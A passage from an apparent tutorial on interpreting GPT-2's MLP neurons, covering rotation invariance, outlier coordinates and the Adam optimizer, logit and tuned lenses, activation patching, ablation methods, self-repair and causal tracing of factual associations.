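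The rotation also doesn't change vocabulary projections. A value v becomes vQ and E becomes QᵀE, so their product (vQ)(QᵀE) is still vE, and the neuron keeps its list of top tokens. Lengths of keys, values and stream vectors, and cosine similarities between them, also stay the same because a rotation preserves lengths and angles. The rotation does change how many coordinates exceed a given threshold and which coordinates are largest.

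### What LayerNorm requires first

The argument holds only if normalisation treats all directions alike. Dividing a vector by its length does, but GPT-2's LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, multiplies each coordinate by its own gain and adds an offset, which treat some directions differently from others.

LayerNorm's gain and offset can be folded into the weights that follow, using the formula given earlier for keys and biases. For the final LayerNorm, the gain folds into the unembedding matrix and the offset becomes a bias on the logits. The unembedding then needs its own copy of the weights, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for the token embeddings.

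According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), LayerNorm doesn't commute with an arbitrary rotation because subtracting the mean removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). For example, the vector (3, 1) has a mean of 2 and becomes (1, −1). If you first rotate it by 45 degrees, then subtract the mean of the rotated coordinates and rotate back, you get (0, 1) instead. The remedy is to subtract the mean in advance from everything written to the residual stream: each embedding, each value, each row of the attention output matrix and each output bias. The stream then always has a mean of zero, so LayerNorm's own mean subtraction doesn't change it.

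LayerNorm's mean subtraction then has to be deleted before rotating, or it will remove a direction that carries information. This step is easy to miss in TransformerLens because its LayerNorm for folded models still centres the vector before normalising it, according to the comments in *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm_pre.py* (2026).

Besides folding and centring, the library's compatibility mode centres the unembedding. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, this changes the logits but not the log probabilities. A test of whether processing or rotation has altered the model should therefore compare probabilities.

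### Why the neurons can't be rotated

The same trick fails on the hidden vector, because there is a nonlinearity between the two matrices. For example, ReLU maps the hidden vector (2, −2) to (2, 0). If we instead rotate the vector by 45 degrees before ReLU and rotate the result back afterwards, the first rotation gives (2.83, 0), ReLU leaves this unchanged, and the second rotation returns (2, −2). The second neuron's activation is now −2 instead of 0, so the layer's output changes. With GELU, the result is about (1.95, −0.05) without the rotations and about (2.00, −2.00) with them.

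The nonlinearity fixes the neuron basis. You can renumber the neurons if you reorder their keys, biases and values to match, but you can't replace two neurons with mixtures of them and keep the same function.

An MLP layer's output is a vector in the residual stream, so its 768 coordinates are no more privileged as a basis than the stream's. This is one reason to expect smaller circuits when using the MLP's hidden activations instead of its outputs, as Arora and colleagues found.

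### Outlier coordinates in trained models

Trained models treat some of the stream's coordinates differently from others, though they have no obvious reason to if the function doesn't depend on those coordinates. Tim Dettmers, who studied how to store large transformers at lower precision, found that a few stream coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. A large feature pointing in a random direction would be spread over all d coordinates, with roughly 1/√d of its length in each, so something must be lining the features up with the axes.

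In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah at Anthropic trained a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 in a batch of 128 sequences. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers, and the number increased from earlier to later layers.

The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also used kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are:

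kurtosis = average of (xⱼ − x̄)⁴ / [average of (xⱼ − x̄)²]²

Here xⱼ runs over the coordinates of the stream at one token position, and x̄ is their mean. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. In a high-dimensional space, the coordinates of a randomly oriented vector look like draws from a bell curve, and so do those of a sum of such vectors. If no axis were special in the model, kurtosis should therefore be about 3. If 767 coordinates look like draws from a standard bell curve and the last one is 20, the kurtosis is about 91. After a random rotation, the 20 contributes only about 0.7 to a typical coordinate, and the kurtosis falls to around 3.

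Elhage and colleagues found that the kurtosis of their model's activations was far above 3 across the layers, and that a fixed random rotation brought it almost exactly to 3. A high value shows that the axes are special, but a value of 3 doesn't show that they aren't, because it could also come from features that happen to follow a bell curve.

### Ruling out LayerNorm and rounding

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the heavy tails because it treats coordinates separately. The researchers replaced it with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and has one learned scale for the whole vector. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its tails were, if anything, heavier.

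Another suggested explanation was rounding error. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. Elhage and colleagues first rotated all the weights of the trained model. The loss barely changed, and it varied much more between random seeds.

They then trained two new models with fixed random rotations built in. One applied the same rotation each time a layer read from the residual stream and the inverse of that rotation each time a layer wrote to it. The other used a separate rotation for every read and every write. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the baseline, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, so transformers evidently don't need special coordinates in the stream.

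In the model with one shared rotation, however, the tails reappeared after the rotation, in the vectors that entered the layers' weight matrices. In the model with separate rotations, those vectors had only small tails, mainly in early layers. So the outliers lined up with the axes in which the layers' weights were stored, and became large only when all the layers used the same axes.

### The case against Adam

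That left the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam but said they hadn't proved it.

Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam also divides each weight's change by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. For a gradient of (3, 1), gradient descent steps along (3, 1), but Adam's first step is along (1, 1), since each entry is divided by its own size. If we rotate the problem by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83) and Adam again steps along (1, 1). In the original axes, this step points along (1, 0), while gradient descent would still step along (3, 1). Adam's path through training therefore depends on the axes in which the weights are stored.

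A direct test is to train the same model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In one such comparison, a 12-million-parameter model learned to write simple children's stories. Its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 under Adam and stayed near zero under SGD, though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making activations easier to store at low precision, cites this result among several lines of evidence that the outliers are side effects of optimization.

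In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison on models with GPT-2's architecture and 130 million parameters. They also built OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam to the rotated gradient and rotates the resulting step back. OrthoAdam keeps Adam's speed but does not favour the axes of the weights.

| Optimizer | Kurtosis of the stream | Perplexity |
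| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (also scales each weight separately) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The SGD models trained eight times as long as the others. The Adam and OrthoAdam models had equal amounts of training. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 3 with OrthoAdam, while perplexity was nearly the same.

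All five models in the table also had two changes to the architecture, a normalisation with a single scale and an attention softmax that lets a head attend to nothing. OrthoAdam needed both. With ordinary LayerNorm, kurtosis under OrthoAdam went back up to 188, and with the ordinary softmax it went up to 323. In a longer run with the ordinary softmax, kurtosis was 446 at the first token of the text and 20 at later positions. Adam is therefore one cause of the outliers in GPT-2's original architecture, but not the only one.

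*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) supports this with architectural changes that make activations much smaller even though training still uses Adam. It argues that models use outliers to rescale other activations through the normalisation step, and that an explicit rescaling mechanism makes the outliers unnecessary. The two explanations are compatible. A large component in any direction would increase the divisor in the normalisation step, so the need to rescale could explain why the residual stream has a large component, and Adam could explain why that component lies along a coordinate.

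One reason to use Adam despite this side effect is speed. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) tested versions of Adam ranging from the ordinary one to one that divides all the gradients by a shared number. The shared divisor removed the dependence on the axes, but that version needed about eight times as many steps as ordinary Adam to fit its training data.

Training makes some coordinates of the residual stream outliers, although the model would compute the same function if the stream and the weights were rotated together. Zeroing an outlier coordinate is still unsafe because, unlike a rotation, it removes a large component that later layers and their LayerNorms have adapted to.

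### How much meaning the stream's coordinates carry

A coordinate could be special without being large, so in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) looked directly for meaning in the coordinates of 12 models, including all four sizes of GPT-2. For each stream coordinate in one model, they used one set of sentences to find the most strongly correlated coordinate in another, then measured the pair's correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating one model's stream. If the coordinates were arbitrary, the rotation would not change the correlations.

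The choice of basis made a small difference. Between Pythia 160M and the other models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation, and the original coordinates gave the higher correlation for all 12 pairs. They also matched features such as grammaticality and the sensory associations of words slightly better than randomly rotated ones did. But a rotation optimised for the best match beat the original coordinates for every model and every target.

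A stream coordinate is therefore a slightly better place to look for meaning than a random direction, but much worse than a well-chosen one. In Pythia models, the advantage over random directions was close to zero before training and grew during training. De Varda and colleagues suggest that it may come from the MLP neurons, which do have a basis that recurs between models. If a stream coordinate gets most of its input from a few neurons, it could respond to the same things they do, though nobody has tested this yet.

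### Why vocabulary projection fails in early layers

The early values in the Wikipedia model may have predicted the next word so badly because early layers don't write in the directions the unembedding reads. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured this in models with GPT-2 Small's size and general design but no bias terms, trained from scratch on web text.

Oskin passed the output of each attention and MLP layer through the final LayerNorm and the unembedding, and measured the angle between the resulting scores and the model's final logits. An angle of 0 degrees would mean that the layer wrote exactly the final prediction, and 90 degrees that its scores were unrelated to it. For MLP layers, the angle was about 85 degrees (cosine 0.09) through most of the model, then fell over the last four layers to about 55 degrees (cosine 0.57). For attention layers, it stayed between 75 and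 96 degrees throughout.

An early neuron can strongly affect the prediction without favouring any sensible tokens. Suppose the unembedding uses only the first of two stream coordinates. An early neuron writes (0, 5), which doesn't directly change any logit. A later neuron with the key (0, 1) and the value (1, 0) responds to this by writing (5, 0), which does change the logits. Projecting the early neuron's output onto the vocabulary gives zero for every token, even though the prediction depends on that neuron.

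The trained models seem to build their final state mostly by adding new content, rather than by gradually rotating early content towards the unembedding. Oskin found that the best-fitting rotation explained only 38% of the change across the last four layers. The residual stream also grew 1.74 times longer, which a rotation can't do. The last few MLP layers wrote nearly all of the winning token's logit. On average, the final prediction ranked first and stayed there from around layer 9, but at 39% of positions it did so only in the last layer.

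Oskin argues that a model's working content lies away from the unembedding's directions because attention averages vectors from different positions, and would blur their predictions together if those vectors already contained predictions. Turning the vectors that attention mixes by 10 degrees towards the final prediction raised the loss 64 times as much as turning them by 10 degrees at random. When each position kept its own turned vector, with no averaging, the two raised the loss about equally. This explanation doesn't apply directly to MLP layers, because they don't mix positions. Oskin suggests they write at a similar angle because they share the residual stream with attention.

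These results come from one design at one scale, and only five of the nine training runs produced a usable model. The angles were consistent across those five.

### The tuned lens

A partial remedy is to learn a correction for each layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, start from the observation that the logit lens treats everything the later layers would have added as zero. If those layers add a similar vector on every input, leaving it out distorts the result. They also found that the arrangement of the stream drifts from layer to layer. The tuned lens adjusts for both. For a stream vector h at layer ℓ, it computes

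logits = LayerNorm(hA_ℓ + b_ℓ) E

The matrix A_ℓ starts as the identity and the vector b_ℓ as zero. Training adjusts them to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones, without changing the model.

Belrose and colleagues report that the logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but poorly for several other model families. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token was often the current input token in more than half of the layers. The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens across the families they tested, including GPT-2.

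The tuned lens is less clearly useful for reading single neurons. Belrose and colleagues projected the weights of a small Pythia model and scored how closely related the top tokens were, comparing real weights with shuffled ones. For keys, the gap between real and shuffled weights was 0.018 with the logit lens and 0.030 with the tuned lens. For values, it was about 0.01 with both. The tuned lens also raised the scores of shuffled weights, so top tokens that look coherent aren't evidence without that baseline. A projection of a value through the tuned lens should use only A_ℓ, because the offset b_ℓ applies to the whole stream and would push the same tokens up every neuron's list.

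The tuned lens also can't show how the model reaches its prediction. As Oskin points out, a learned map can translate an early state into the final answer whether the model rotates that state or writes the answer separately. If a tuned lens gives "Paris" at layer 3, the state there predicts "Paris", but layer 3 may not have written it.

### Comparing separately trained models

Oskin also compared the directions that represent concepts in two models trained from different seeds. With the models aligned as closely as possible using their unembeddings, the concept directions were 89.7 degrees apart on average, about the angle expected between unrelated directions. Repeated measurements within one model differed by only about 20 degrees.

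Two runs can therefore use unrelated stream directions for similar purposes. You can't move a key from one run of GPT-2 to another and expect it to detect the same thing, and a low cosine similarity between keys from different runs doesn't show that the neurons differ. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this by matching neurons on their activations over the same text, which don't depend on which stream directions each model uses.

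### Checks to run

You can test a claim about stream coordinates or MLP outputs by multiplying the recorded vectors by a random rotation and repeating the analysis. If the rotated coordinates give results just as good, the original ones weren't special. For a claim about neurons, you can rotate the recorded post-GELU activations instead, as Gurnee and colleagues did for universal neurons. Several rotations are better than one, since a single rotation could give good results by chance. De Varda and colleagues averaged over ten.

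You can check the processing itself by rotating the stream and all the weights together, after folding and centring. The neuron activations and output probabilities should stay the same up to rounding. If they change, the most likely causes are a LayerNorm that still subtracts the mean or a bias that you forgot to rotate.

**Measure kurtosis.** This takes a few lines for a tensor `resid` with one row of 768 numbers per token:

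```
def kurtosis(x):
    x = x - x.mean(-1, keepdim=True)
    return (x**4).mean(-1) / (x**2).mean(-1)**2

Q, _ = torch.linalg.qr(torch.randn(768, 768))
before, after = kurtosis(resid), kurtosis(resid @ Q)
```

It helps to report kurtosis separately for the first token, which often has the most extreme outliers. In a 130-million-parameter model that Kaul and colleagues trained in the usual way, kurtosis was 515 at the first token and averaged 142 at the others. Raw values shouldn't be compared between GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL. A single dominant coordinate gives a kurtosis close to the width of the residual stream, so wider models can reach higher values. It is also worth checking whether the software subtracts 3, as some statistics packages do.

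**Recomputing cosine similarities without the outlier coordinates** shows whether those coordinates dominate the result. Suppose two residual stream vectors each have a value of 100 in the same coordinate, and their other 767 coordinates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Their cosine similarity is about 0.93, but it drops to about zero without the shared coordinate. Belrose and colleagues had this problem in Pythia 12B, where two outlier coordinates that appear at layer 4 dominated their comparison of layers. They could see the stream changing gradually with depth only after removing both coordinates.

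A random rotation won't reveal that outlier coordinates dominate a cosine similarity, because it leaves every cosine similarity unchanged. You need to remove those coordinates before rotating. Keys and values need the same check, since Kaul and colleagues found that the largest weights in their models acted on the outlier coordinates. Two values may look alike mainly because both write strongly to one of them. It's best to report the similarity with and without these coordinates. The model does use them, so the similarity without them isn't automatically the right one, but a similarity that depends on one or two coordinates out of 768 is poor evidence that two neurons do the same job.

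## Measuring the effect of a layer and of a neuron

To learn whether an answer depends on a neuron, you have to change its activation and see whether the output changes. GPT-2 Large has 184,320 neurons, so it makes sense to test whole MLP layers first and then single neurons in the layers that affect the answer.

### Layers first, then neurons

The first four steps below follow *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024). The fifth repeats the procedure at a finer scale.

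1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". They should have the same number of tokens, so that positions line up.
2. Choose a score, usually the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other.
3. Run the model on one prompt, called the clean prompt, and save the output of every MLP layer.
4. Run it on the other, corrupted prompt, replacing one layer's output with the saved one. Record the score, then do the same for each of the other layers.
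5. In the layers with large effects, patch one neuron's activation at a time, using the hook after GELU.

If d is the logit difference, the share of it that a patch restores is

recovery = [d(patched) − d(corrupted)] / [d(clean) − d(corrupted)]

With d at 2 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and −0.5 after the patch, the recovery is 2.5/5, or 50%.

A logit difference is unaffected by anything that raises both answers' logits equally, and it is close to linear in what each component writes, while a probability is not. With only two possible answers, adding 2 to the logit difference can raise a probability from 27% to 73%, or from 98.2% to 99.8%. But the logit difference can also improve when a patch simply damages the model, because the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer and damage will often reduce that answer's lead. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two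 logits separately.

At one token position in GPT-2 Large, this procedure takes 36 runs for the layers and 5,120 for the neurons of one layer, about a thirty-sixth as many as patching every neuron in the model. Attribution patching is faster. Like the attribution scores described earlier, it uses gradients, and it estimates the effects of all the neurons at once. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that it can seriously underestimate the effects of some components, so a neuron with a low estimate may still have a large effect.

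Starting with layers can also miss neurons. If two neurons in a layer have large opposite effects, the layer may score zero and be dropped from the search. Neurons in different layers can also depend on one another. Suppose a later neuron fires only when neurons A and B both do. Restoring only A or only B in the corrupted run has no effect, because the other is still off. Patching from the corrupted run into the clean one finds both, since losing either breaks the behaviour. If A or B alone is enough, restoring either one restores the behaviour but removing only one has no effect, so it's worth patching in both directions.

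### The neuron that promotes "an"

In the LessWrong post on the "an" neuron mentioned earlier, Miller and Neo used this method to study how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an", which depends on a word the model hasn't produced yet. They struggled to find a prompt that made GPT-2 Small predict "an", so they switched to GPT-2 Large. Even then, they had to add an opening sentence, "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear", to make the model predict an article. When the next sentence began "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", the model gave "an" a probability of 64%. Changing "apple" to "lemon" made "a" more likely than "an".

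The logit lens showed the residual stream moving towards "a" for most of the model, then swinging sharply towards "an" after the MLP in layer 31. Patching from the apple prompt into the lemon prompt also pointed to layer 31, which recovered 49% of the logit difference. Layer 0 was the only other MLP layer that stood out. Miller and Neo then patched the neurons of layer 31 one by one. Neuron 892 alone recovered 50%, slightly more than the whole layer.

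They made two further checks. The neuron's value has a much larger dot product with the embedding of "an" than with those of most other tokens, and no other neuron in the model has nearly as large a dot product with "an". They also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The relationship was noisy, perhaps because several other neurons also promote "an". The model predicted "an" only 1,500 times, although the word occurred 12,000 times.

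This is strong evidence that neuron 892 promotes "an", but much weaker evidence about how the model determines that "an" is right. Restoring an activation from the clean run also restores the result of all the earlier computation behind it. Here that includes detecting "apple", and patching attention suggested that this information reaches "picked" around layer 26. The neuron's key also points partly towards "an", so Miller and Neo suspect that the neuron partly boosts a signal already in the residual stream.

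A reader asked in the comments why layer 31 seemed to contribute 1.5 to the logit difference and the neuron only 0.4. The two numbers came from plots with different units, one showing raw logits and the other the share of the logit difference recovered. This doesn't explain why layer 31 recovers only half the difference when the logit lens makes it look responsible for nearly all of it. Miller and Neo weren't sure, but suggested that on the lemon prompt a later MLP layer adds to the score of "a" regardless of what layer 31 does.

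Another reader asked whether they had tried many tasks and reported the one that worked. They answered that this task was the first thing they looked at, during a 48-hour hackathon, and agreed that the patching result covers only this prompt. A third reader pointed out that the token "an" can also begin a longer word, such as "antagonist", so a neuron that promotes the token isn't necessarily about the article.

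Searching by output weights alone worked less reliably. A neuron in layer 28 that seemed to match "though" correlated poorly with predictions of "though", because it also promotes "however". Miller and Neo then required that the neuron promote one token far more than any other, and that no other neuron promote that token as much. In the five best pairs under this rule, the neuron correlated strongly with predictions of its token.

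### Why the first MLP layer keeps appearing

Layer 0 probably stood out because it supplies later layers with the token's identity, a role that has little to do with articles. In GPT-2, the first MLP layer seems to act as an extension of the embedding, and its output seems to be the main source of this information for later layers. The two prompts differ only in "apple" and "lemon", so restoring layer 0's output at that position gives the later layers the original word back.

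*Copy Suppression* (2023) provides the clearest evidence. In an experiment on GPT-2 Small, the researchers subtracted the token embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer wrote to it. Over 3,000 web documents, the average loss fell from 3.047 to 3.044, so the model did no worse without the original embedding.

One possible cause is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. If a token's embedding went straight to the unembedding, "Obama" after "Barack" would get the same score as "Barack" after "Obama", because both scores would be the dot product of the two embeddings. Something early in the model has to correct this. Neel Nanda proposed a similar explanation but described his evidence as only suggestive.

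The layer also matters on other tasks. In indirect object identification, the model reads a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and should answer "Mary". According to *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), removing the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small reverses the model's preference between the names, while removing any other MLP layer alone has little effect. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports the same pattern after fine-tuning on the task. For continuing sequences such as "1 2 3", *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) finds that layers 0 and 9 are highly important. Layer 9 has a more specific role. Before it, the logit lens tends to show the last number repeated, and after it, the next number in the sequence.

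You would therefore expect a large effect from layer 0 on almost any task. Before concluding that it does something specific to yours, it helps to ablate it on unrelated text and see whether the damage is just as great.

### What to put in place of an activation

Ablation needs no second prompt, but you have to choose what replaces the activation, and that choice can determine the result. For example, a neuron might have an activation of −0.1 on 95 tokens out of 100 and 6 on the other five, which gives a mean of about 0.2.

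| Replacement | Change where the neuron was at 6 | Change where it was at −0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | −6 | +0.1 |
| Mean | −5.8 | +0.3 |
| Activation from a random token | −6.1 (95% of the time) or 0 (5%) | 0 (95%) or +6.1 (5%) |

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there's no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. A neuron that sits at 3 on every input carries no information about the text, yet setting it to zero could still do a lot of damage, because the later weights have adapted to its constant contribution. The problem is usually worse for a whole MLP output, because setting that to zero also removes the constant part of everything the layer writes.

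Replacing the activation with its mean keeps that constant part, but the mean may be an activation the neuron never takes. In the table, it makes the neuron write a little of its value vector on every token, including the 95% where it was quiet. For such neurons, *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) describes using the most common activation instead, which here is −0.1.

Resampling replaces an activation with the one from another input, so each neuron gets a value it actually takes. But the results are noisy, and a single draw can leave the activation unchanged or switch on a neuron that should be off. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used 15 alternative prompts with a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and still found large differences between individual draws.

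*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the inputs you choose. If every prompt asks for the country of a political leader, these methods can find the components that distinguish Angela Merkel from Joe Biden. They will miss a component that signals "the answer is a country", because it does the same thing on every prompt. This can be useful if you want to leave general grammar intact, but a null result applies only to what differed between the prompts.

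The score matters as well. A logit difference covers two tokens, whereas the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution before ablation, P, with the one after it, Q:

KL = Σ P(w) log[P(w)/Q(w)]

The KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after ablation is zero if nothing changed. If ablation turns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is about 0.19. An average over a large text can hide large differences between tokens. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), removing the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small gave a divergence of 0.414 on the group of tokens it affected most and progressively less on the other groups. On some tokens, the layer's contribution was slightly harmful.

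### Ablating universal neurons

Ablation can also test a whole class of neurons, as Nandan and colleagues did with universal neurons, which fire on the same inputs in separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small. Most of these neurons had appeared by the first checkpoint, at 100,000 steps, so the study can't show exactly when they appeared. Over 80% persisted between checkpoints, and the least stable ones were in roughly layers 2 to 5.

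The researchers set all the universal neurons to zero and measured the loss and the KL divergence. Both rose substantially at every checkpoint they tested. When they ablated one layer at a time, the first layer had by far the largest effect. This is hard to attribute to universality alone, because GPT-2 depends heavily on its first MLP layer anyway.

More surprisingly, they report that ablating all the non-universal neurons, about 94% of GPT-2 Small's MLP neurons, changed very little. This is hard to reconcile with *Interpretability in the Wild*, where removing every MLP layer except the first took the average logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. The tests differ, since one used ordinary text and the other a single task, but it would be sensible to repeat the non-universal ablation before relying on it. A better control would ablate equal numbers of universal and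 non-universal neurons from the same layer, matched for the size of their contributions. For now, the results are stronger evidence that universal neurons matter than that the others don't.

### Why the effects don't add up

Neuron 892 in layer 31 recovered 50% of the logit difference, and the whole layer recovered 49%. The other 5,119 neurons therefore had almost no net effect, but some of them could have had sizeable effects in opposite directions, as in the toy layer described at the start. If their net effect had favoured "a" slightly more, layer 31 would have scored lower, and the search might never have reached neuron 892.

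The effect of duplicate neurons can also be missed when they are removed one at a time. Suppose two neurons each add 3 to the logit of the right answer, which leads by 4. Removing either one leaves a lead of 1, so the answer stays the same and neither neuron seems to matter. Removing both leaves a deficit of 2. The logit difference drops by 3 when either neuron is removed, which is another reason to prefer it to accuracy. It doesn't always help, because a later attention head or neuron can also respond in an all-or-nothing way. The same can happen with layers. For example, removing any one MLP layer after the first has little effect on identifying the indirect object, but removing all eleven reverses the answer.

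Later layers can also compensate for a component you remove. McGrath and colleagues studied this by comparing a component's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the component's output adds to a logit while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when you ablate the component and let later layers respond. On 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation can also disrupt later layers.

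They found two reasons why ablating an attention layer lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer had contributed. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLP layers lowered the answer's logit by less. For example, if a component adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP layer responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

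Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that several model families, including GPT-2, partly compensate on ordinary text when a single attention head is removed. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, and part of it came from the final LayerNorm. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10, of which a head supplies 0.5. Removing the head lowers the logit to 9.5, but it also shortens the residual stream. If LayerNorm's divisor falls by 2% as a result, the logit rises back to about 9.7, and the head's measured effect is about 0.3 instead of 0.5. By their rough estimate, this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. Zero ablation distorted the divisor most, sometimes enough that removing a helpful head raised the correct logit.

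Individual MLP neurons accounted for some of the remaining compensation for a removed attention head. In Llama 7B, the last-layer neuron that compensated most offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Such neurons usually lower the correct answer's score, and they lower it less once the head is removed. Which neurons compensate depends on the text. In Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons changed slightly, but these changes largely cancelled out.

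These neuron results come from removing attention heads, so it is still unclear how much later layers compensate for one missing MLP neuron. The LayerNorm mechanism should apply to anything that writes to the residual stream. Measuring both the direct and the total effect, and repeating the ablation with the LayerNorm divisor held fixed, shows how much compensation might explain a small effect.

### False positives from patching a direction

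Patching can also exaggerate. A concept may be spread over many neurons, so researchers sometimes patch a direction in the hidden vector instead of a neuron. For a unit vector v, patching from hidden vector a into hidden vector b gives

b + (a·v − b·v)v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching activations along a direction v can change the model's output even when the model doesn't use v. This can happen when v is the sum of two directions. The activations differ between the prompts along the first direction, but the output matrix maps that direction to zero. The activations are the same on both prompts along the second, but the output matrix would pass on any change there. Patching along either direction alone doesn't change the output. Patching along their sum does, because the difference along the first direction moves the activations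 along the second.

Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden units, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is zero for every input. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. The output is now the same as for x = 5, although the third unit, which normally determines it, is still 1.

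This can easily happen in GPT-2's MLP layers, because the output matrix maps at least three quarters of the hidden space's dimensions to zero. Makelov and colleagues tested it on the task with Mary and John, patching between sentences that differed in the order of the names. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it has the desired effect on the output. A drop above 100% means the patch reversed the model's average preference.

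| What they patched at the last token | Drop in logit difference |
| --- | --- |
| Learned direction in layer 8's hidden vector | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part the output matrix ignores | 13.5% |
| The whole hidden vector of layer 8 | −8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% |

The first row alone doesn't show that layer 8 carries the order of the names, because most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't influence the output, and patching the entire layer slightly helps the original answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream passed the corresponding tests, and they regard it as one the model really uses.

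Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that these are facts about how the network represents information, not illusions. They also find the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching the direction in layer 8 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a 46.7% shift is large for one component when several contribute to the task.

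The reply also challenges the test. In the toy network, the third unit clearly carries the input, yet removing the part of its direction that has no effect on the output cuts the patched result from 5 to 1.8. This drop occurs only if the shortened vector isn't rescaled. Rescaling it to unit length brings the result back to 5, but the misleading direction then gives 5 too. The test can't distinguish the two directions in the toy network because that network has only one output. An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 768 outputs, so the test is more informative there.

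A simpler check is to patch the whole layer at the same position. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder pushes the output the other way. Methods trained to produce the largest possible effect tend to find such parts. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of patching everything. The residual stream direction in the table also has a larger effect than the whole residual stream, so an excess means that the effect is inflated, not that the direction is meaningless.

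Comparison with the whole layer is also useful for single neurons, but removing the part that the output matrix ignores is a poor test for them. In GPT-2 Small, that part contains on average three quarters of the squared length of a neuron's own axis, so many ordinary neurons would fail. There is also more reason to treat a neuron as a real unit than to treat a learned direction as one, because the neuron is part of the layer's privileged basis.

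## Testing whether an MLP layer stores a fact

Patching and ablation show which activations an answer depends on, but the claim that a layer stores a fact is about its weights. An MLP layer might matter for the answer "Seattle" because its weights link the Space Needle to Seattle, or because it applies the same general processing to every name. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to distinguish these two explanations in GPT-2 XL. They first traced factual answers through the model's activations, then rewrote facts by changing the weights of a single MLP layer.

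### Causal tracing on one prompt

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". Causal tracing needs three runs.

1. **Clean run.** Run the model on the prompt and save the residual stream at every token and layer.
2. **Corrupted run.** Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves. The rest of the prompt stays intact. The model no longer knows which landmark the prompt is about, so "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
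3. **Restored run.** Repeat the corrupted run, but at one token and one layer put back the saved state from the clean run. Let the rest of the model compute as usual, and record the probability of "Seattle".

The third run is repeated for each combination of token and layer. Two differences summarise the results:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

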